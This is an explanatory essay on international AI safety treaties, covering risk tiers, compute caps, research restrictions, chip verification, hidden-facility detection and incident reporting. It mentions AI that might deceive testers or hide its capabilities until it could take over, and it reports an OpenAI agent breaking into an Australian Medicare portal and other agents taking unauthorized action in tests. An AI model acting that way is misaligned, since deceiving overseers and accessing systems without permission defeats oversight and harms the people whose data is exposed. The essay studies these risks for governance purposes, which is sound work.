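The safety protocol that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose for their framework convention restricts AI systems according to their estimated risk. Its main duty is that no state may allow anyone under its control to develop or use a system that poses an unacceptable risk to global public safety, unless the international community authorises it. Below that level, the rules depend on the tier:

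1. Negligible risk. No common restrictions apply, and each government can regulate as it likes.
2. Manageable risk. Everyone who develops or uses the system needs a licence. National regulators could issue licences under common standards, which might include outside safety tests and enough security to stop determined hackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.
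3. Tolerable risk. Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system.
4. Unacceptable risk. Nobody may develop the system until better safety and control methods reduce the risk to a tolerable level.

Five bodies would run this scheme. A council would make the political decisions, including where to set the boundaries between tiers. A scientific commission would estimate how risky different types of system are. An agency would write the licensing standards, accredit national regulators, issue licences in countries that have no regulator, and monitor compliance. The joint laboratory would be the only place allowed to train models above the limit for licensed development, and would also do safety research. An adjudicator would settle disputes.

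The company would first need to know its new model's tier. The commission would use tests of similar models and indirect measures, such as training computation, to estimate the model's risk. If the estimate fell in the second tier, the company would apply for a licence. If it fell in the third, the company could not build the model, but the laboratory could if the agency recommended it and the council agreed.

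The scheme sensibly separates a political question, how much risk people will accept, from a scientific one, how much risk a system creates. Nuclear regulators do something similar, typically requiring the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core to stay below one in 10,000 a year. But engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, whereas Cass-Beggs and colleagues concede that methods for assessing AI risk are at an early stage. Human extinction would also be far worse than a damaged reactor, so the acceptable chance should be far lower than one in 10,000, and no existing test could show that a frontier model met such a standard.

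One cautious proposal is that when scientists disagree, regulators should collect a reasonable range of estimates and act on the most pessimistic. This would also give developers a reason to improve the tests. The rule works if the range is narrow, but for frontier models it is extremely wide, so regulators would either ban them all or face a long argument about which scientists count as reasonable.

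The third tier's joint laboratory would remove the competition that tempts companies to neglect safety, but a system that escaped from it would be just as dangerous as one that escaped from a company. Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept this, and would expect even the laboratory to hold back from training the most powerful models possible if capabilities advanced quickly and nobody had a reliable way to control them.

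### Test results that trigger a pause

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed earlier proposals and suggested a "conditional AI safety treaty". Developers could continue to build more powerful models but would have to pause if tests revealed an unacceptable risk. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it would make no exception for an international laboratory.

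AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models for governments, would set a compute threshold, revise it over time, and use it only to identify which models to examine. A developer whose model crossed it would have to let public testers examine the model at agreed intervals during development, with access to its internal workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors would check the company's security and management, including whether staff put safety first in practice. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk from loss of control, other malfunctions or misuse, governments would have to make sure development paused.

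A government that doubts the danger could accept this treaty more easily than a ban, because it would expect the tests to find nothing. The tests would also take place during training, which the Council of Europe convention mostly does not cover.

However, the treaty depends on tests that Scholefield and colleagues themselves describe as immature. Small changes in a question's wording can significantly change a model's score. Nobody can list in advance every capability that might cause a disaster, and the UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also warn that a superintelligent system might deceive its testers by appearing cooperative until it could take over.

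Tests can also exaggerate the danger. Luca Righetti, whose work the review discusses, points out that a model that answers biology questions correctly may still give little help to a beginner in a laboratory. He suggests more convincing tests, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Such a trial might persuade a sceptical government, but the developer would have to wait for the result.

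The proposal is unclear about what happens when a test is inconclusive. It says that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which would put the burden of proof on the developer. But governments have to impose a pause only if the institutes "determine" that the model does pose one, which puts the burden on the testers. Because the tests are immature, many results will support neither conclusion. Drafters should state that an inconclusive result on loss of control requires a pause, since governments can lift a mistaken pause but might not be able to undo the effects of a mistaken approval.

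### The 2023 draft treaty for a compute cap

An earlier proposal relied much less on testing. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty with two thresholds. Developers who used more than 10^21 FLOP would have to follow safeguards such as outside audits and information security. States would forbid any system above 10^24 FLOP (a million billion billion operations). They would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computation these needed.

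The draft is now mainly of historical interest, but three problems with its wording are still instructive. First, it counts only operations at 32-bit precision. Developers can train with less precise arithmetic, at 16 or 8 bits, and a company could argue that none of those operations count.

Second, it forbids people to possess or use systems above the higher threshold, as well as to develop them, so a university with a copy of one on its server would be in breach. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 such models, and anyone could download the weights of many of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

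Third, Miotti defines human-level AI as AI that achieves human-level performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks". Lawyers could read this as already covering widely used chatbots, or as covering no system until it matches people at nearly everything. Each government would be free to choose the reading it preferred.

The draft's higher threshold has held up better than its definitions, although there is no consensus on the right number. Scholefield and colleagues compare it with several other thresholds, including one in a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, and find that proposed international agreements generally set lower thresholds than national and EU rules do.

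| Rule or proposal | Threshold in FLOP | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^21 | Safeguards |
| Miotti | 10^24 | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Reporting and approval before training |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Ban |
| Bilge's draft treaty | 10^23 | Development only in a joint laboratory |
| Bilge's draft treaty | 2.5 × 10^25 | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Classification as a model with systemic risk |
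| President Biden's 2023 executive order | 10^26 | Reporting |

The highest figure in the table is 100,000 times the lowest. Part of the gap comes from the figures' different purposes, since a duty to report can start at a level where a ban would be absurd. The rest exists because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system. Training computation tends to rise with capability, but this is only an observed pattern.

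### The agreement against premature superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Their draft is the most detailed and strictest of the four proposals. They also published it in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026. Under the draft, the parties, led by the United States and China, would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, but people could keep using existing models.

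The main limits are these:

- Nobody may use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. This applies to every model that developers created before the agreement took effect.
- Anyone who plans a training run above 10^22 FLOP must report it first and submit the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
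- Anyone with a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must keep them in a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor them. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Nobody may do certain kinds of AI and chip research.

Under the list of approved methods, a developer who invents a new training method may not use it in a large run until an international technical body has approved it, whereas most laws allow whatever they don't forbid.

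The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A critic could reasonably object that nobody can safely test for that, and that any developer would deny having such a plan. To deal with this, the draft has the parties presume that a developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence. Officials then only have to decide whether someone exceeded 10^24 FLOP or another limit, not whether a system is superintelligent. This is a good solution for drafters, but it makes the choice of limit even more important.

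Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They limit training compute instead, and chose a limit below what developers were already using, which leaves a margin for better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent because its limits forced navies to scrap dozens of ships.

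The obvious drawback is that people would lose whatever benefits more capable AI could bring. Scher and colleagues reply that hospitals, companies and individuals could keep using existing models, and that the technical body could authorise larger training runs for specific purposes, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. This answers the objection only in part, because much of the hoped-for benefit, such as faster progress across all the sciences, would come from general-purpose systems that the agreement is meant to prevent.

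In the rest of their reply, they argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and that governments already impose strict rules, such as those on the nuclear industry, to guard against dangers hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. This argument should carry weight even with someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand. It won't persuade someone who thinks the chance is negligible, or that advanced AI would prevent other disasters of the same size.

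A second objection is that dangerous models may already exist below or outside the limits. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable of greatly speeding up the creation of superintelligence, so they concentrated on new training. They acknowledge that if developers had already trained a system that could do so, or that could cause a catastrophe, governments would also have to control how people ran it, which would be much more intrusive. Their judgement of existing models is now more than a year old. The AI agents that took unauthorized action during tests in July 2026 did so while running, so a limit on further training would not have stopped them. Drafters would need to test existing models again before promising that everyone could keep them.

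The main disagreement over the conditional treaty is whether tests would give enough warning. If they can reveal a dangerous capability while there is still time to pause, a general ban would sacrifice a great deal for little extra safety. But if a system can go from harmless to uncontrollable between two tests, or hide what it can do, the pause would come too late. Nobody can settle this today, so a government's choice between a general ban and a conditional treaty should depend largely on how much it trusts the tests.

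### What sixteen chips can do

The limits on training and on chips support each other. Suppose someone keeps 16 H100s in a private building, just within the limit, and secretly tries to train a forbidden model. Each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 percent of this speed. Together they perform:

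16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP a second

To reach 10^24 FLOP they would need:

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

Scher and colleagues calculate that the project would take two years, because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation. Either way, the chips would be well out of date by the time it finished. A group with 1,600 chips could finish in under three weeks, which is why the agreement requires large groups of chips to be in monitored facilities.

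The limit on further training of existing models is much easier to break because it is ten times lower. The same 16 chips could reach it in six months on the first set of assumptions, or in about ten weeks on the second. Someone could therefore download a powerful existing model and illegally improve it without owning enough chips to attract an inspector. The simplest fix would be to lower the number of chips that people may keep unmonitored. Scher and colleagues say it might have to fall to eight, although smaller groups of chips are harder to find. A cap of eight would only double the time needed to reach the training limit.

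### How a fixed threshold wears away

These times also assume that training methods stay the same, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that the computation needed for a given capability in language models falls by a factor of three each year.

If the factor is r and the legal limit stays at T, then after n years a developer who obeys the law can train a model as capable as one that would need

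T × r^n

with today's methods. The table applies this to a limit of 10^24 FLOP. The column for a factor of six is a test of how much a faster rate would matter.

| Years after the limit is set | Equivalent in today's FLOP, factor of 3 | Equivalent in today's FLOP, factor of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.16 × 10^26 |

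After three years, the limit would allow training worth 27 times as much at the slower rate and 216 times as much at the faster one. At the slower rate, a lawful model would match one that the EU would classify today as posing systemic risk, and at the faster rate, it would match one above even the Biden order's threshold.

The factor of three is an average, and progress can be much more sudden. The same study credits the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with reducing the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress at once. The estimate is also based on past progress. AI systems that help with AI research could raise the rate, and a treaty that assumed a factor of three would then become outdated even if everyone complied.

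The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the threshold through an adjustment procedure like the Montreal Protocol's. Miotti provides for a review at least once a year, but by then the limit could already allow three to six times as much as its drafters intended. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, think reviews may be needed every couple of months. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it.

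Even a perfect procedure would eventually fail if progress continued, because ordinary home computers would become powerful enough to need monitoring. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor them, and consider it morally undesirable to try. After only three years at the slower rate, giving the same protection would mean lowering the limit on training from 10^24 to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and the number of chips that people could keep unmonitored from 16 to about half of one.

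### Restricting research

This is the main reason why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research, which they describe as controversial and normally a bad idea. Their draft covers four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train;
- ways to spread training across many places, which would let people avoid monitored facilities;
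- better methods for manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international division with a representative from each party would classify this work as "controlled" or "prohibited". Researchers could continue controlled research if their government monitored it and made it available for review. They could not do prohibited research, and states would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing it. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

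Without limits on algorithms research, better algorithms could gradually make every rule about computation ineffective. But it would be very hard to decide which research to forbid, as the transformer shows. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced it in 2017 as a better way to translate text. An official reviewing the proposal in advance would probably have classified it as research on a specific application and let it continue. To catch the next transformer, officials would need to forbid a large amount of work that turns out to be harmless.

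Scher and colleagues point to American law, which since 1946 has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone discovers it. They also mention the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to avoid some especially dangerous genetic experiments. Both cases show that governments and scientists will sometimes limit research, but each concerned a narrower field than AI. Knowledge of machine learning is already spread across universities and companies worldwide. Scher and colleagues also accept that a few people working on a different approach to AI might need only ordinary computers.

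A less drastic version would restrict only work intended to evade the treaty, such as methods for hiding a large training run among many small groups of chips. Governments could agree on that more easily, and it would interfere with far fewer researchers. It would protect monitoring for longer, but ordinary progress in algorithms would still gradually make the threshold ineffective.

### Red lines and the statement on superintelligence

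Two public appeals from 2025 say what their signatories want governments to ban, but do not specify how a treaty would work. One, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched that September with more than 200 prominent signatories. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, or people must never do with it, and to enforce those limits. Governments had not done so by late November 2026.

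Some of the campaign's example bans cover uses of AI, such as giving it control over nuclear launches or letting it pose as a human. Others cover the systems themselves, such as AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation, or that people cannot immediately shut down.

Red lines have a political advantage over compute thresholds, since they leave most AI unrestricted and anyone can understand why they exist. The bans on self-copying and on systems that people cannot shut down also address loss of control directly. But officials could not yet apply them as rules. Suppose testers ask a model on an isolated computer to copy itself to another machine, and it succeeds. If the ban covers the ability to self-copy, the developer must stop, and so must the developer of any other model that is good enough at managing computers. If it covers only unauthorised copying,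 the developer may continue until the model actually copies itself without authorisation.

The 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a single prohibition. Nobody would develop superintelligence until a broad consensus of scientists held that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the project. Tens of thousands of people have signed it, according to Scher and colleagues. Unlike most red lines, it includes a condition for ending the ban. But it does not specify which scientists would have to agree or how anyone would measure public support, so people who wanted a permanent ban could always claim that the consensus was not broad enough, and impatient governments could claim that it was.

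Scher and colleagues suggest somewhat firmer conditions, including a field of safety research that has solved problems for years, agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Once these were met, a globally monitored project would proceed with caution. The conditions still require judgement, particularly because nobody can test a method on superintelligence before it exists. A treaty should therefore also name the body that decides whether they are met and the majority it needs.

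### Turning a red line into a rule

A treaty could make the red line on shutdown enforceable by adding limits that apply before a system is finished. It would forbid any system that people cannot reliably shut down. It would also forbid training runs above a fixed amount of computation, on the ground that nobody can yet show that the resulting system could be reliably shut down. In smaller runs, developers would test at set intervals whether they could still interrupt the model, including when it had a reason to resist, and would suspend training after a failed or inconclusive test.

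The tests could stop a training run below the ceiling, but they should not authorise one above it until they are much more reliable. Otherwise a company could use a pass on an unreliable test to exceed the one limit that does not depend on testing. The duty to test and suspend should also apply to existing models, including those that companies use only internally, because a ceiling on new training does not cover them.

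Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that need further study, and the right ceiling may be higher or lower than 10^24. This uncertainty is another reason to make the ceiling easier to lower than to raise.

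## Checking compliance and reporting incidents

A limit on training compute is worth little unless each government can check that the others respect it. Suppose the United States and China agreed to keep every training run below 10^24 FLOP. An inspector walking through a data centre could not tell whether the chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide an inspector's task into three parts: establishing that the chips in known data centres are not doing forbidden work, that all newly made chips go to known data centres, and that nobody has a hidden facility large enough to break the limit. They reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most of the attention goes to the known data centres. But they expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first, which would leave inspectors monitoring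 only the chips that governments choose to show them.

### Finding the chips

The parties could begin with a register in which each data centre operator reports how many AI chips it has and where they are, and updates the entry when it sells or moves any. Inspectors would visit, compare a random sample of chips with the register and count the rest. Cameras and guarded exits would stop anyone from removing chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that governments could do all this with existing technology, provided they let foreign inspectors in.

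New chips are relatively easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories produce all the main processors, although he called the figure speculative. Inspectors could follow every chip from those factories to a registered data centre.

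Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It matched just 15 percent of the total to specific buildings, but it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

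Plan A, a proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China, is more optimistic. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that owners could declare, and a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects. Yet one percent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, enough for 20 hidden facilities with 10,000 chips each. The argument about pace also assumes that the open projects keep advancing. If a fixed ceiling stopped them, a slow secret project could overtake them.

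Chips could also help prove their own location, which would spare governments some visits. Trusted servers around the world would each send a chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its reply. A government that extracted the key could put it in another computer near the server and move the chip anywhere.

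*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method highly and describes American export controls as a chance to test such tools before a treaty depends on them. Governments should take that chance, but success would be only limited evidence that the tools could enforce a treaty, because smugglers are weaker opponents than a state that has the chips in its own laboratories.

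### Finding out what the chips are running

Inspectors can audit computation much as accountants audit money. The operator declares every job its chips ran. Inspectors check that the jobs are real and that together they account for all the time the chips were available.

Take a data centre with 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and suppose inspectors can confirm jobs worth 7 million. At the speed assumed earlier for the 16 chips in a private building, the unexplained 200,000 chip-hours would allow

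200,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP

The unexplained part is less than a third of the 10^24 FLOP ceiling, but if inspectors assessed each month separately, the operator could spread a forbidden run over four months. It is also almost three times the proposed limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. To rule out a breach of that limit, inspectors would have to explain more than 99 percent of the chip-hours.

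Inspectors can test whether a declared job is real by re-running randomly chosen pieces of it and comparing the results. If one piece in 20 were false, checking 60 pieces would give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false piece. Power meters would add a second check, because undeclared work uses electricity that the declared jobs can't explain. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not yet been peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that an operator might forge a convincing record of a job its chips never did. They list better tests for such forgeries among the unsolved problems.

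Re-running a job also requires the developer's code and perhaps the model's weights. Scher and Thiergart think governments may come to guard these as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, connects this problem with Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's work on why arms control is so rare. The access that would prove compliance can also reveal secrets that a rival could exploit.

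One answer is a small data centre that both sides trust. The inspecting government supplies and guards the computers, and the inspected government controls what information leaves the building, so the inspectors learn only whether the declared job was genuine. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", since each side would have to believe the other had not tampered with the building or the machines.

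A cruder method needs no access to code. Engineers connect chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything outside. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates, so slow links make it impractical for the groups to train together. Each group can still answer text queries. Inspectors only need to check the cables and watch the cameras. These limits would obstruct some lawful work with images and video, and they would fail if researchers learned to train efficiently over slow connections.

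Security features inside the chips would give inspectors the clearest view, but they are not yet trustworthy. Baker and colleagues mention that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. A government would have far more money and could take the chips apart. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. Four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

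If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, they can require the owner to switch it off, and they can check that it draws no power. That works today, but few governments would accept it for chips that hospitals and businesses depend on.

### Looking for hidden facilities

A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts. It needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one open study, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary air conditioning.

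Electricity records are also a weak way to identify data centres, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw the same kind of steady load day and night. A cluster of only 100 chips draws about as much power as any one of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

The table also shows how long each facility would take to exceed a limit if its chips again achieved 40 percent of their top speed.

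| H100s in the hidden facility | What someone outside could see | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | An unusually large cooling plant | 3 days | 4 weeks |
| 1,000 | Ordinary commercial chillers | 4 weeks | 9.5 months |
| 100 | Ordinary air conditioning | 9.5 months | 8 years |

Satellites can therefore find sites large enough to break a 10^24 ceiling in days, but they would probably miss a smaller site that took a month. A ceiling of 10^25 would be much easier to verify but would allow more capable models. Each time the parties lower the ceiling to offset better algorithms, they will also have to find smaller sites.

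These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide their chips. A government could put its chips under a factory that already uses a lot of power, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open research suggests.

A secret facility still needs researchers, electricians and cooling technicians. Any of them might talk to a foreign intelligence service or contradict a colleague in an interview. Treaties can encourage such disclosures by rewarding and protecting whistleblowers. Whistleblowers should be able to report directly to the international body, since their own government may be breaking the rules.

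*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relies heavily on whistleblowers to catch a developer who scatters a training run across many small sites. It argues that the developer would need tens of thousands of small installations, and that nobody could guarantee the silence of all the technicians who would have to visit them. This is convincing for a network of that size. But a small, loyal crew could run ten containers with 100 chips each, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month if they trained together efficiently.

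### What governments could use today

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long most of these methods would take to prepare. The table follows Baker and colleagues for whistleblowers and interviews.

| Method | What it mainly checks | Estimated preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of breach, but unreliably | Little |
| Registers and chip counts | Declared chips | Under 1 year |
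| Satellite images | Large hidden sites | Under 1 year |
| Jointly monitored entrances and exits | Chips that leave declared sites | Under 2 years |
| Secure devices fitted beside existing chips | Location, and possibly what the chips run | 1–2 years to develop, about 1 more to produce and install |
| Location from reply times | Where chips are | 2–4 years |
| Tamper-evident chips | Interference with the hardware | 1–5 years |
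| Secure monitoring inside new chips | What the chips run | 3–5 years |

The estimates are rough and assume that somebody does the work, so a method that Scher and Thiergart estimated would take two years is not necessarily ready two years later. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorted 20 hardware methods by feasibility. Those a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips, proofs of what a training run did and hardware off-switches, were still in research and development.

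If governments started funding this work in January 2027, the slower items in the table would be ready between 2029 and 2032. Even on the tobacco convention's schedule, AI limits would not come into force before 2031, so the technology need not delay a treaty much if engineers start work during the negotiations. An emergency agreement would have to begin with inspectors, cameras and the owners switching off their chips.

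### Nuclear safeguards and chemical weapons inspections

The IAEA's nuclear inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, compare the amounts with the operator's records, and use seals and cameras between visits. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month, because turning it into a weapon could take about that long.

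The same reasoning implies much shorter inspection intervals for AI. A facility with 10,000 chips can pass 10^24 FLOP in three days, so inspectors who visited monthly would discover the breach after the developer had finished. They would need to monitor large sites continuously.

In the 1980s the IAEA checked Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. States responded in 1997 with a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors wider access to undeclared places in countries that accept it. Chemical weapons inspectors have had similar trouble. By 2023 they had overseen the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, but investigators concluded that the forces of one member, Syria, had used chemical weapons again after its declared stockpile was gone.

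Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection at short notice anywhere on another member's territory, including at undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues include challenge inspections in their AI agreement. But no state requested one in the chemical convention's first 25 years, probably in part because a government damages itself if it accuses another and the inspection finds nothing. An AI treaty could reduce that deterrent by having the international body carry out a few such inspections each year at sites it picks at random.

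The nuclear comparison works best for the supply of chips. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only specialised plants can produce, and a frontier model needs chips that only a handful of factories make. In both cases, inspectors can monitor the few facilities that production depends on. The comparison also works for the largest data centres, which are as hard to hide as a nuclear reactor.

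Inspectors cannot account for a trained AI model the way they account for plutonium. A country that hands over eight kilograms of plutonium no longer has it, but a developer who surrenders one copy of a model may keep another, and no inspector can prove that a file has no duplicate. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The parties would have to keep the weights from ever leaving a guarded data centre, which is impossible for the many models that anyone can already download.

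AI inspectors also have no instrument that measures how dangerous a model is, and experts don't yet agree on what a model's internal workings reveal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a contrasting case from nuclear arms control, in which a 1987 treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. The missiles carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation.

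Bans on research are harder still to verify, because inspectors cannot physically detect an idea for a better algorithm. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but accepts that some are not ready and others may be undesirable. Large experiments would leave traces in computing records, unlike theoretical work done by two researchers at a whiteboard.

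NIPP (2026), an American national security think tank, rejects the comparison with arms control. It argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over its inputs, such as computing power, chip factories and talent. This is a fair warning against treating chips as warheads, since most chips are used for harmless work. But under a treaty, inspectors can count computing power and chip factories to find out where a forbidden training run could take place, without treating each one as a weapon.

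### Why four weak methods may not make a strong one

Since every method misses something, a treaty would combine several. Suppose that chip records, satellite images, electricity data and whistleblowers each have a 0.3 probability of detecting a secret facility. If the four are independent, the facility escapes them all with probability

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

At least one method therefore detects a breach with probability 0.76. By the inequality p × C > G, a penalty of about 1.3 times the gain would deter the breach, compared with 3.3 times if only one method were used.

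Methods are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the others' chances of success. That is doubtful here, because a small site has a small cooling plant, electricity bill and staff. Koopmanschap and Barten find that all the signals weaken as facilities shrink.

Suppose half of all secret facilities are large and careless, and each of four detection methods finds them with probability 0.6. The other half are small and well hidden, and no method ever finds them. Each method then has an average detection rate of 0.3. Together, the four methods find 97 percent of the careless facilities and none of the hidden ones, so the overall probability of detection is 0.49, compared with 0.76 if the methods were independent. A government that knows how to build the hidden kind would have no chance of being caught, even though it is the kind of government inspectors most need to catch.

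Baker and colleagues describe their six methods as "largely independent", and some of them are. If an operator forges a power reading, for example, an electrician could still report it. But interviews and whistleblower programmes both fail if the staff stay loyal, and one corrupt supplier could undermine several kinds of monitoring hardware. Drafters choosing a new method should therefore ask whether it would still work if the others failed. An informant in a chip company's sales department might add much more than a second satellite, which would add little to the first.

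More methods also produce more false alarms. If each of the four wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent data centres, and the errors are independent, about 185 in every 1,000 innocent centres will trigger at least one false alarm. The parties could wait for signals from two methods before demanding an inspection. This would cut the false alarms to about 14, but it would also cut the chance of detecting a real breach from 0.76 to 0.35, even if the methods were independent. A better rule would let one signal trigger a simple step, such as a request for records, and reserve inspections for cases that remain unexplained.

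### The Medicare breach

A duty to report incidents is much easier to implement than inspection because it requires no new chips and no foreign inspectors in data centres. Other governments would also learn of failures that they might otherwise hear about from the news, if at all. Without such a duty, this information can travel slowly, as it did in an Australian case from 2026.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. The agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved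 both public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of past runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for tips from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email.

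OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the company's delay and said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

### What a clause on the 1986 model would have required

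States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it entered into force the next month. It covers accidents that release, or are likely to release, radioactive material and could affect safety in another country. The state where the accident happened must notify the affected states "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then supply further information to help them limit the harm. Each party must also name a contact point for such notices that is available at all times.

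Under an AI version of that clause, the United States would have had to notify Australia, because OpenAI is under American jurisdiction. That duty would have helped only if American law had required OpenAI to tell the US government first. The table shows how the clause would apply to each delay in the Medicare case.

| Delay | Length | Effect of a clause on the 1986 model |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 54 days | None, because nobody can report what nobody has noticed |
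| From the record to the email | At least 29 days | Cut to a few days at most, if "forthwith" counts from discovery |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 9 days | Cut to about a day, if the contact point has to alert senior officials |

The clause could therefore have removed most of the last 38 of the 92 days. To shorten the first 54, the treaty would also have to make developers log what their agents do and review the logs soon after each run. That takes more work than sending an email, but OpenAI's later search through billions of runs suggests that a large developer can do it.

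A reluctant government might also deny that the clause applied. The agent had read program files and non-public statistics, and the American authorities could have argued that this had no significance for Australia's safety. An AI clause should avoid that argument by requiring the developer's government to report every case in which an AI system gains unauthorised access to a computer in another country, whatever the damage.

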